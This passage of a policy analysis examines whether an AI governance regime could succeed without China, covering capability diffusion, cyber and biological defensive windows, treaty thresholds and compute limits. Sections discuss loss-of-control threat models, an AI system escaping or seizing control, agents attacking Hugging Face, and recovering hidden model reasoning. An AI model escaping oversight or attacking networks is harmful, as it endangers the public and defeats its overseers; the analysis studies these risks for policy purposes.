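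With delayed releases, companies would keep building at full speed but hold new models back longer for safety tests. Suppose following the Americans saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months. Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capability inside the companies grows as fast as before.

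Such a delay would help defenders but do little against a system that escaped before release. The first few months could also be awkward, because Chinese developers would already have learned from the models on sale, and their newest releases might match anything ordinary American customers could use.

ChinaTalk reports that Chinese resellers, known as transfer stations, offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and that some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. It also notes that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, so hiding a model's reasoning offers only partial protection. Both practices would keep diffusion going during a slowdown. American companies would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

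### If Chinese research is stronger than assumed

Gan's follower does little research of its own, progressing as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. The 16-to-1 compute ratio that ChinaTalk cites would give leading Chinese developers about 6%. Gan also calculated catch-up times for stronger followers that start with the same six-month lag.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Diffusion's share of its progress | Catch-up time |
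|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 |

Research speed depends on the square root of compute in this model, so one-sixteenth of the compute gives a relative speed of 0.25. That is close to the second row and means a catch-up time of about nine months. Parrack's ratio of nine to one gives a relative speed of 0.33 and a catch-up time between eight and nine months. In the last row, the follower has as much compute as the leader and catches up in less time than its lag, because its compute keeps growing while the leader stands still.

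Compute may not be the best guide to research ability. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that DeepSeek and others have trained powerful models with a fraction of the compute their American rivals use. But some of that efficiency may come from following the leaders, so Chinese developers may not be able to repeat it at the frontier, where they would have no one to follow.

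The November rule on renting chips is another indication of how much Chinese developers rely on their own work. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, and that the rule gives a lead of about six months in compute. In Gan's model, losing a third of its compute would slow the follower's own research by about 18% but lengthen the catch-up time by only a month or so, because that research contributes so little to catching up.

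Moonshot's expectations suggest a larger effect. According to The Business Times, the company expects the loss of all its overseas compute to stretch the interval between major releases from six months to twelve or more. Moonshot relies on rented chips more than most, so it isn't typical. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains the difference in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Limits on distillation delay updates to existing models because they affect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model. Limits on compute affect the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. Gan's single measure of capability combines pretraining and post-training.

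If Chinese research is stronger than Gan assumes, chip controls lengthen the catch-up time by more than his baseline suggests, and defences against distillation lengthen it by less. Members would also have less time. A cautious government that planned for a lag of four or five months, and a catch-up time 50% longer than that lag, would count on having about six to seven and a half months. That is close to the present measured lag, so the countdown view may give a usable planning figure even though its reasoning is wrong.

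China's lag could shrink in 2027. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs near the level of leading Western developers. If they can, Chinese research will speed up just when members might want to slow down.

### If AI takes over the research

All these estimates draw on a period when people did most of the research, before the self-accelerating progress that worries Amodei. In Gan's full model, which allows for some of that acceleration, research becomes ten times as productive over the 18 simulated months, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A lead of a few months near the end is therefore a very large advantage in ability, and each month of delay gives up more of that advantage.

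Automation could also let Chinese developers use the capabilities they have already copied to do their own AI research. They seem to have copied coding best, and AI research is mostly software work. A Chinese developer with a good enough coding model could keep improving it after American developers stopped, without slowing down in the way the simple formula predicts. Gan's full model captures part of this effect, since the follower's research also speeds up as its models improve. A chip shortage would still limit how many experiments the Chinese developer's agents could run.

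Automation could help the leaders instead if they kept their best models for internal research. Chinese developers would then have less to copy while American capability continued to grow. That would widen the lead, but members would be racing in private rather than slowing down.

How well the time is spent also depends on when a slowdown starts. The AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing to begin roughly when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its team members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start sooner. The group thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability, which would keep such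 an agreement possible.

If members pause without China, they can use up their lead only once before they have to rebuild it. In Gan's slower, 36-month scenario, the best time for the leader to pause is almost 15 months after AI begins to automate engineering. Members who paused at the first alarm would have little time left to pause again when the more dangerous models arrived.

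## How much outside capability a regime could tolerate

Members can use up their lead only once, so they need to know what they must achieve with it. Because China already has capable models, it is more useful to judge whether a regime has failed by how capable outsiders can become before members lose the protection they wanted than by whether China is outside the rules. That threshold depends on the kind of limit each danger requires.

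### Three kinds of limit

- An absolute level is a degree of capability that nobody may reach, inside the regime or outside it.
- A minimum lead is the distance that members must keep ahead of the best outsider.
- A minimum defensive window is the time that must pass between a dangerous capability appearing among members and its becoming available to people outside the rules.

The same outside developer can satisfy one limit and break another. Suppose members have just built a dangerous model and a Chinese developer is six months behind. That gap satisfies a limit requiring a lead of at least four months. But if the defences take nine months to build, the six-month lead is three months too short. If nobody can control a model of that kind, members have already broken the absolute limit by building it, and the Chinese developer will break it in six months.

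Scher and colleagues propose an absolute limit on training compute, which is easier to check than capability. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Without China, this limit would fail from the start, because the largest Chinese runs have already used about 20 times as much compute. Members couldn't enforce it through chip controls either. The new American threshold for renting chips to Chinese-owned companies without a licence is 750 H100s, which could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about 39 days at 40% utilisation.

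The limit would also have to fall every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP could match today's 10^24 FLOP run in just over four years. Their treaty therefore also restricts research on algorithms, but members could not restrict that research inside China.

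A minimum lead matters most to a government that fears being overtaken. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement. In its example, China is a member, and the concern is that a weaker state outside the agreement will acquire enough chips for a frontier run. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so that much notice would let the members stay ahead. China already has large data centres, so members of a regime without it would not get months of warning while it built them. They would need a large enough lead to cover the time they need to restart.

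Suppose members need one month to notice that China has sped up, one month to agree to restart, and three months to train and test a stronger model. These steps take five months in total, so they must begin while China is still at least five months from catching up. If China needs six to seven and a half months to catch up, which is the cautious estimate, members could halt for only one to two and a half months. If it needs twelve months, they could halt for seven.

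### The defensive window

For misuse, outside capability is tolerable as long as the window exceeds the time needed to build defences. Let W be the window, D the time that defenders need, and f the warning they get before the capability appears. The condition is

W + f > D.

If members overlook a dangerous ability until months after they have built the model, f is negative.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. She distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can keep watching the frontier because few companies can afford the largest training runs, but they can't keep a fixed capability rare for long. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good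 gaming chip only a couple of years later. Members can lengthen the buffer by holding back new models or forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, but they can't make it permanent.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead. As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also increase the performance a given budget can buy, so the biggest spenders move on to new capabilities (the performance effect).

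With algorithms becoming three times more efficient each year, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $111 million in two years and $12 million in four. A company that kept spending $1 billion a year would, after four years, be training models that would have cost $81 billion at the start. Leading companies therefore tend to reach each new dangerous capability first, which gives a regime that covers them time to test for it and prepare.

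Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) are less confident that leaders will stay ahead. They expect each extra dollar of training to buy less improvement, so "meek" models trained on modest budgets would approach the best ones. If so, defenders would gradually lose the advantage of better models. Pilz and colleagues accept that this can happen when performance nears a ceiling, but they think a leader could still defend itself by running far more copies of its model than an attacker can. This defence works better against a criminal gang than against a state with its own data centres.

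Defences include much more than AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes a capability will spread and looks for ways to reduce the harm. It divides these into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or more costly; defence, which stops an attempt from succeeding; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. For an attack on a power grid, police cooperation across borders is avoidance, AI that finds and repairs software flaws is defence, and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid is remedy.

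D therefore covers more than writing a software patch, because a government has to identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Partial defences still help, since a hospital with backup power is safer even if its suppliers' software remains insecure.

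A regime could build the rule into its own limits by letting members train or release stronger models only when defences are ready. Finke considers a similar condition and warns that nobody yet knows how best to measure progress towards it. Companies would also have an incentive to technically pass the test without reducing the danger.

### A cyber window of three months

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Kimi K3, which completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, followed on 16 July. By this measure, the gap between the two models was 100 days.

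That is short compared with the time it takes to repair software. Anthropic says the industry usually makes a flaw public 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. The median time to patch a flaw fully is 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to figures from the telecommunications company Verizon reported by CyberScoop. The table follows a flaw that a defender found on 7 April and that took the full 90 days to patch.

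| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A defender finds the flaw with Mythos Preview |
| 90 | The patch comes out and the flaw becomes public |
| 100 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 133 | Median date for full patching |

If the patch had been ready on day 45, the median fix would have come on day 88, just before Kimi K3 arrived, and half would have come later. In 2025, the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. Many organisations would therefore still be exposed after a one-year window.

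Better models have so far found flaws much faster than people can fix them. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software. Five months later the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's ledger. Of roughly 26,000 findings, 202 had been fixed, and only 9.8% had reached the people who maintain the software. Someone has to check each finding before reporting it, so some of the rest may turn out to be harmless. But there are too few people to check and repair code, so a longer lead would achieve little unless members also paid for that work.

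In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) finds something "fishy" about the data and criticizes Anthropic for not releasing details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already find many of the same flaws in April, so there was hardly any window for that skill. UK AISI tested a different skill, carrying out a long attack, and found Mythos Preview clearly ahead of earlier models.

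The 100-day figure is uncertain because ten attempts are too few to establish when a capability first appeared. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten attempts in 35% of such tests, and one that succeeds 5% of the time will do so in 60%. Kimi K3 may have succeeded by chance, or an earlier model may have failed by chance. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure. Kimi K3 averaged 17, close to the 16 of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February and well short of the 22 of Mythos Preview from April. By that measure, Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

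Reliability also matters, but an attacker can partly make up for low reliability by trying repeatedly. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, while Kimi K3 completed it in one of 10. At Kimi K3's rate, an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed would have a better-than-even chance of success after seven attempts and a 90% chance after 22. UK AISI estimates that one full run cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so 22 runs at that price would cost about $1,000. An attacker could also try each of a hundred small companies once and expect to break into about ten.

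Real defenders make repeated attempts much harder, because staff monitoring a network might block an attacker after the first failed attempt. The simulated network had no defenders, so AISI cannot say whether even Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The window has therefore probably closed for small, badly protected organisations. It may still be open for well-defended ones, but no published test shows for how long.

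The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot has since removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without that filtering, but it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever the leading models improve, so a slowdown by the regime's members would also restrain Moonshot's open releases, as long as the company kept to that aim.

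### Biology needs a longer window

Toner's list of defences against biological weapons includes screening orders for genetic material, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease surveillance. These take far longer to build than a software patch. The US government issued its first guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010, but no president ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen until 2023. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. The vaccine's development was exceptionally fast and built on years of earlier research, but about 1.5 million people had already died of the disease.

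If a serious set of biological defences takes three years and the Chinese lag in biology is seven months, the same as in general capability, the rule requires 29 months of warning. Toner thinks the buffer for one danger, AI that helps novices make known pathogens, had already begun by February 2025, when OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of this ability. With a seven-month lag, Chinese models would have reached that point in autumn 2025, long before such defences could be ready. No one has measured the lag in biology, so the date is only an illustration.

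A better model also helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Specialised biological models also need little compute. Training AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. A regime aimed at frontier models would miss such tools even if China joined.

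The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that when people run capable models on their own hardware, nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards. Biological defences therefore have to work after an attacker has the model's advice. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment as well as DNA screening, since an attacker with perfect instructions still has to obtain materials and do the lab work. Members can start on these measures without knowing which model will be dangerous or waiting for China.

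Scher and colleagues doubt that defence and adaptation can be enough. They expect some AI-enabled weapons to be cheap to use and impossibly difficult to defend against, and think attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defence eventually wins. Toner agrees that the buffer could be too short, especially if several dangers arrived at once. But permanently preventing the spread of a given capability would require increasingly intrusive surveillance, and Toner expects it to fail anyway. On this evidence, members have good reason to start funding biological defences now, because these take years to build and a few extra months of lead would help little.

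### When a lead helps against loss of control

If any AI system above some capability level is dangerous, a regime would have to keep outsiders below that level, because a lead over them only delays when they cross it. Toner explicitly excludes such risks from the argument for adaptation, because people have long experience with misused technology but none with machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that even if the leading developers recognise that a model is uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, falling costs let a growing number of other developers build one.

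An exception is the slower loss of control that Bernardi and colleagues consider, in which a society gradually hands important decisions to AI until nobody can supervise them. Members could prevent much of this at home by limiting automation in critical roles and requiring human approval, however capable Chinese models become.

A lead helps protect against a system that escapes or seizes control if members use the time for safety research and outsiders adopt the results. Members have to find a method that works, and Chinese developers have to apply it before their own models reach the dangerous level. If the research takes eight months and adoption takes three, the lead has to be at least eleven months. Developers would readily adopt a method that made their models more useful, but they might reject one that slowed them down.

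Members might hope to shorten the research by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues think early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that any system strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They also think it would be hard to know whether the AI doing the research was trustworthy.

A lead can also help if it gives members the means to detect and stop an outside system. They could try to contain a system that had already escaped, using stronger AI and many more chips to find its copies and repair the flaws it exploits. Or they could stop the project before a system escapes. The draft treaty begins with export controls and sanctions against states that refuse to join. If these fail, it allows members to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means.

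Containment requires members to notice the escape in time. OpenAI didn't notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face until it was over, so it seems optimistic to expect foreign defenders to detect an escape from a Chinese laboratory quickly. The defending AI must also be under control, which is doubtful if nobody knows how to control such systems. Pilz and colleagues warn that it might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. If it did, members would be creating a powerful autonomous system of their own.

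Other countries would have little time to stop the project beforehand. Scher and colleagues admit that as long as AI chips exist, a country that decided to break the limit might be able to build a dangerous system quickly. On the 50,000 H100s of the earlier example, a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 14 hours, so foreign intelligence services would have to discover the plan before training began.

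Sabotage or an air strike would also be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Beijing might mistake a cyberattack on its data centres for the start of a wider war, or retaliate against American data centres. The threat alone could push China to hide its projects and spread them out, making them harder to detect later. In the early 1960s, when China had no bomb to retaliate with, the United States considered destroying its nuclear weapons sites and decided against it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

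The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University says that nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although it was made easier by every bomb's dependence on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for frontier training, but a weaker one, because China already has millions of H100-equivalents and can make more.

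A regime whose safety depended on stopping a Chinese project by force would therefore be fragile. Members have better reason to invest in repairing their own networks and in safety methods worth copying, because both are useful even if no Chinese system ever escapes.

The table gives the margin under each limit as of December 2026. A negative margin means outsiders are already more capable than members could safely tolerate.

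| Risk | Type of limit | Present margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on weakly defended organisations | Defensive window | Negative; about three months on one test, less than many organisations need to patch | Moderate |
| Cyberattacks on well-defended organisations | Defensive window | Unknown, possibly some months | Low |
| Biological weapons | Defensive window | Probably negative by years | Low, because nobody has measured the lag |
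| China overtaking members during a halt | Minimum lead | One to two and a half months on cautious figures, about seven on a twelve-month catch-up time | Low to moderate |
| Loss of control above a fixed level | Absolute level | Unknown, because nobody knows the level | Very low |

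## How much participation and compute a regime would need

A government that accepts limits on its own developers will want to know who else has accepted them. Many treaties therefore include a minimum-participation clause, under which the limits bind nobody until enough states, or certain named states, have ratified. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) explains why such clauses help. A country that cuts its emissions alone pays the full cost and receives a small share of the benefit, so it prefers to wait for others. If its promise takes effect only once others have made the same promise, it can ratify early without the risk of having to cut alone.

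### When joining pays

There is no world government to make states join a treaty or comply with it. The treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning each member does better by staying in than by leaving.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that exercises restraint gives up 10 units and provides a benefit of 3 units to each of the ten, including itself. If only one country exercises restraint, it has a net loss of 7 units. If three do, each loses 1 unit, and if four do, each gains 2. A sensible entry-into-force clause would therefore require at least four ratifications.

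The clause does not stop free riding. Each of the six outsiders gets 12 units without joining and would get only 5 as the fifth member, so it stays out. The four members stay in because if one left, the treaty would lapse and that country would get nothing. Participation settles at four, although every country would get 20 units if all ten took part.

Drafters could raise the minimum to all ten countries, so that a single refusal would keep the treaty from taking effect. But if one country refused, the other nine could still gain 17 units each by going ahead without it, and the country that refused would expect them to.

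Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves for a model of this kind that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough. Few states can build frontier AI, which should make agreement easier, but they are far from identical. Counting ratifications would be a poor measure of participation when two countries do most of the frontier AI development.

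Members can also reward states for joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that in game-theoretic models of environmental treaties, members do more when a state joins and less when one leaves. An AI regime could tighten its limits as it grew, but relaxing them to punish a state that left would also endanger the remaining members.

Trade penalties work differently because they grow as more countries join. Suppose each member in the example stops trading with outsiders, so an outsider loses 1 unit per member. With four members, an outsider still does better by staying out (8 units against 5). Once more than seven countries have joined, the rest do better by joining too. *Earth stewardship* describes this kind of change as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which a country is willing to do its part as long as most others do.

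It would be hard to do the same to China. The United States already denies it the best chips without a treaty, so a threat to withhold them would add little. Members could offer chips as a reward for joining, but this would give China no new reason to restrain itself until it joined.

### Four treaties and their thresholds

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Result | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
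| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | In force from January 1989 | Outside until 1991 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force from February 2005, without the United States | Member with no limit on its emissions |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 named states | Still not in force | Signed but has not ratified |
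| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | In force from March 1970 | Outside until 1992 |

The Montreal Protocol began without China or India and then gave them reasons to join. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), it threatened to ban trade with non-parties in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. Members never had to impose the ban. The threat was believable because carrying it out would also have reduced leakage. In 1990 the members agreed to pay developing countries' compliance costs. China joined the following year, and India, which had planned to expand its production, joined in 1992. Each new member shrank the market left to outsiders until they had little choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed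 to Fail*. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) records 170 parties by 2000.

AI lacks some of the advantages that made this possible. Barrett points out that replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the harm they did, and that the companies making them were best placed to sell the replacements. A developer that gives up a more capable model has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

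Kyoto's emissions threshold gave a few countries great bargaining power. The United States had produced about 36% of the industrialised countries' emissions in 1990 and Russia about 17%. After the United States refused to ratify, the remaining countries had 64%, but only 47% without Russia, so Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. Barrett notes that negotiators eased the limits for Russia, Canada and Japan to win their ratification. The clause also depended on ratification rather than emissions cuts. Canada ratified, but in 2006 its emissions were 28% above its target. China counted towards the 55 parties although the treaty did not limit its emissions. An AI regime could likewise recruit China on terms that did not change its conduct.

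The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations ratify it. This rule protects members from being bound while an important rival stays free, but it gives each of the 44 a veto. Nine ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Even so, the signatories have built more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion. Limits can therefore influence states before becoming legally binding, although nobody can be sure how much of this restraint is due to the treaty.

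### China outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a security regime that started without China. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and forbids other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. For 22 years China denounced it as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly, while it continued testing and, according to outside estimates, enlarged its arsenal from roughly 75 warheads in 1970 to over 200 by the early 1990s.

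China did more damage to the treaty's purpose by helping other countries' nuclear programmes. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, wrote that in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. China denies helping Pakistan build the bomb. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it handed over weapon designs that it had bought from Khan's network and that contained Chinese text. China also secretly agreed to build a reactor in Algeria, and the agreement became public only in 1991.

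China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, yet far fewer countries had acquired the bomb by then than many had feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s, but about eight had it when China joined. The treaty was not the only reason, since the United States also protected its allies and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. But China's absence did not make the treaty useless.

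The nuclear precedent is encouraging for a regime that aims to limit the number of dangerous projects, but much less so for one that must prevent them all. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear weapons of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as the kind of failure that would defeat a treaty against superintelligence. In their view, one superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. China's help to Pakistan's nuclear program resembles releasing a model's weights, because in both cases an outsider to the regime gives others a capability that they may pass on. But weights are far easier to copy than a bomb, which requires uranium or plutonium.

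### Why a percentage of world compute is a poor threshold

Drafters might copy the Montreal or Kyoto Protocol and let an AI regime take effect once its members hold, say, 90% of the world's AI compute. The world had an estimated total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so that threshold would leave about 2 million outside the regime. That is enough for 40 simultaneous training runs of 50,000 H100-equivalents each, if the outsiders could bring the chips together.

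Scher and colleagues make the same point in general terms, arguing that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not only from their share of the total. The regime would have to cover more than 99.75% of the 20 million chips to leave fewer than 50,000 outside it.

The percentage can even improve while the danger grows. Suppose every country except China joined, and the rules also applied to the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On the estimates given earlier, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would have remained outside at the end of 2025, so the regime would have covered 91%. In 2026 Nvidia was expected to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei 880,000. If all of Nvidia's went to members and all of Huawei's stayed in China, coverage would rise to 94%, yet the number of chips outside would grow by almost half, to about 2.7 million. (This leaves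 out other chipmakers, smuggling and worn-out chips.)

A government that mainly wants to keep its lead should still watch the ratio of members' compute to China's. But to prevent a particular training run, a government has to watch the largest group of chips that an outsider could use together.

On that basis, the draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about five years for a 10^24 FLOP run, the largest the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues also count chips in different buildings as one cluster if fast connections link them, because a developer could otherwise divide a banned run between sites. The monitoring requirement is much stricter than 90% coverage, and members could not apply it to clusters in China.

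### How better algorithms shrink the limit

Even an exact chip limit becomes less effective over time as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. The next table starts with a 58-day training run on 50,000 H100s and keeps the run length and the world's stock of 20 million chips fixed.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100s needed | Coverage needed to leave too few chips outside |
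|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 50,000 | over 99.75% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | about 16,700 | over 99.92% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 5,600 | over 99.97% |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | about 620 | over 99.997% |

After four years, the run would fit within the 750-H100 limit, below which the American rule on rented chips requires no licence. The small clusters that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would also become more useful, because 16 H100s could train a model of the same ability in about three weeks instead of five years.

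The threefold gain is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Members might get no warning before another jump of that size. Progress could also slow if members stopped much of their research on algorithms, since Chinese developers would have fewer chips for the experiments needed to replace it.

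*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends having an expert panel regularly revise any compute limit, and lowering the limit when a new model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. In an emergency, the draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the change needs the governing council's approval.

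These methods keep a limit up to date for members but do not constrain outsiders. If members lowered their limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP after two years, they would give up roughly the same capability as before, but a Chinese developer could reach that capability with a ninth of the chips it originally needed. A regime without China therefore cannot rely on a chip shortage that is barely severe enough today.

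### What the published designs assume about China

The basic procedures of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depend on China. The United States and China are the first two members of its governing council, and each can veto decisions. Inspectors from both countries must be present and give written approval before anyone starts a training run above 10^22 FLOP. If China stayed out, the council would begin with one member, and members would have to redesign the approval process.

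The treaty is much harsher towards other outsiders. Only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence. MIRI adds that members would ban imports of AI services from non-members and forbid their own citizens to help with banned research anywhere. States that joined would get access to supervised computing clusters for harmless uses. Before leaving, a state would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters, and members could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

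These measures could work against a country with few chips. MIRI expects that a coalition including both China and the United States would make it virtually impossible for anyone else to manufacture the best hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. The same plan would fail against China, because it already has enough chips for large training runs and can replace them with chips it makes itself.

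A place like Taiwan, whose diplomatic status would make signing difficult, could follow the rules without becoming a member. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. China could also accept some limits without joining, though members would have to judge it by its conduct.

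Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign and that only states with much weaker AI industries might stay out. He considers even this pessimistic, since he expects members to press the others to join. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely relax the limits. If members had not agreed on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years.

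International law sometimes lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. In his legal analysis, Finke suggests that an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members could be such a change. But members of a regime that knowingly left China out could hardly claim that they had not foreseen this. They would need an explicit right to relax the rules or withdraw if China came too close to overtaking them.

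A pause could break down even if China joined. Gan applies Barrett's test to an agreement between two leading powers that can pay to monitor each other. In his example, cooperation is worth the cost of monitoring to both powers until month 18.9. After that, growing stocks of compute would let a cheat advance so quickly that adequate monitoring would cost more than cooperation was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan examines, has the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040, much longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

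None of these designs for a halt could meet its goal without China. Pacing among democracies, the second step of Amodei's plan, could however make members' projects safer without China, and it was never meant to stop Chinese developers from reaching the same capabilities later.

### Coverage for each aim

| Aim | Who the rules must bind | Is China needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting members' own risk | Every frontier developer in member states, including its unreleased models and its data centres abroad | No |
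| Delaying misuse | Every developer that could release an equally dangerous model before defences are ready | Only if defences take longer than China's lag |
| Halting superintelligence | Everyone with enough chips for a banned training run | Yes, and eventually nearly every other country |

The United States could begin alone if the goal is to cut members' own risk, because its companies lead the field and had the most serious incidents of 2026. The rules would have to bind all of its leading developers, or an exempt company could take over the most dangerous work. Allied countries would be useful mainly because their joining would leave developers fewer places to move to. The regime could start without requiring a set percentage of world compute or a long list of member states.

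To contain misuse, a regime needs to bind only the leading developers if defenders can finish their repairs before the best Chinese developer catches up with them. Otherwise, the rules must also cover that developer, or members must start the repairs before their own model appears. Compute coverage is a poor guide here because an attacker needs far fewer chips to run a model than its developer needed to train it. A Chinese developer that voluntarily withholds dangerous weights helps as much as one that does so under a treaty, for as long as it keeps withholding them.

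Only a treaty that aims for a halt should require China to join before it takes effect. This would give Beijing a veto, as the test-ban treaty does, but members would lose little because a long halt without China would fail anyway. Members would also need to bring other countries under the rules before falling compute requirements let those countries carry out a banned training run.

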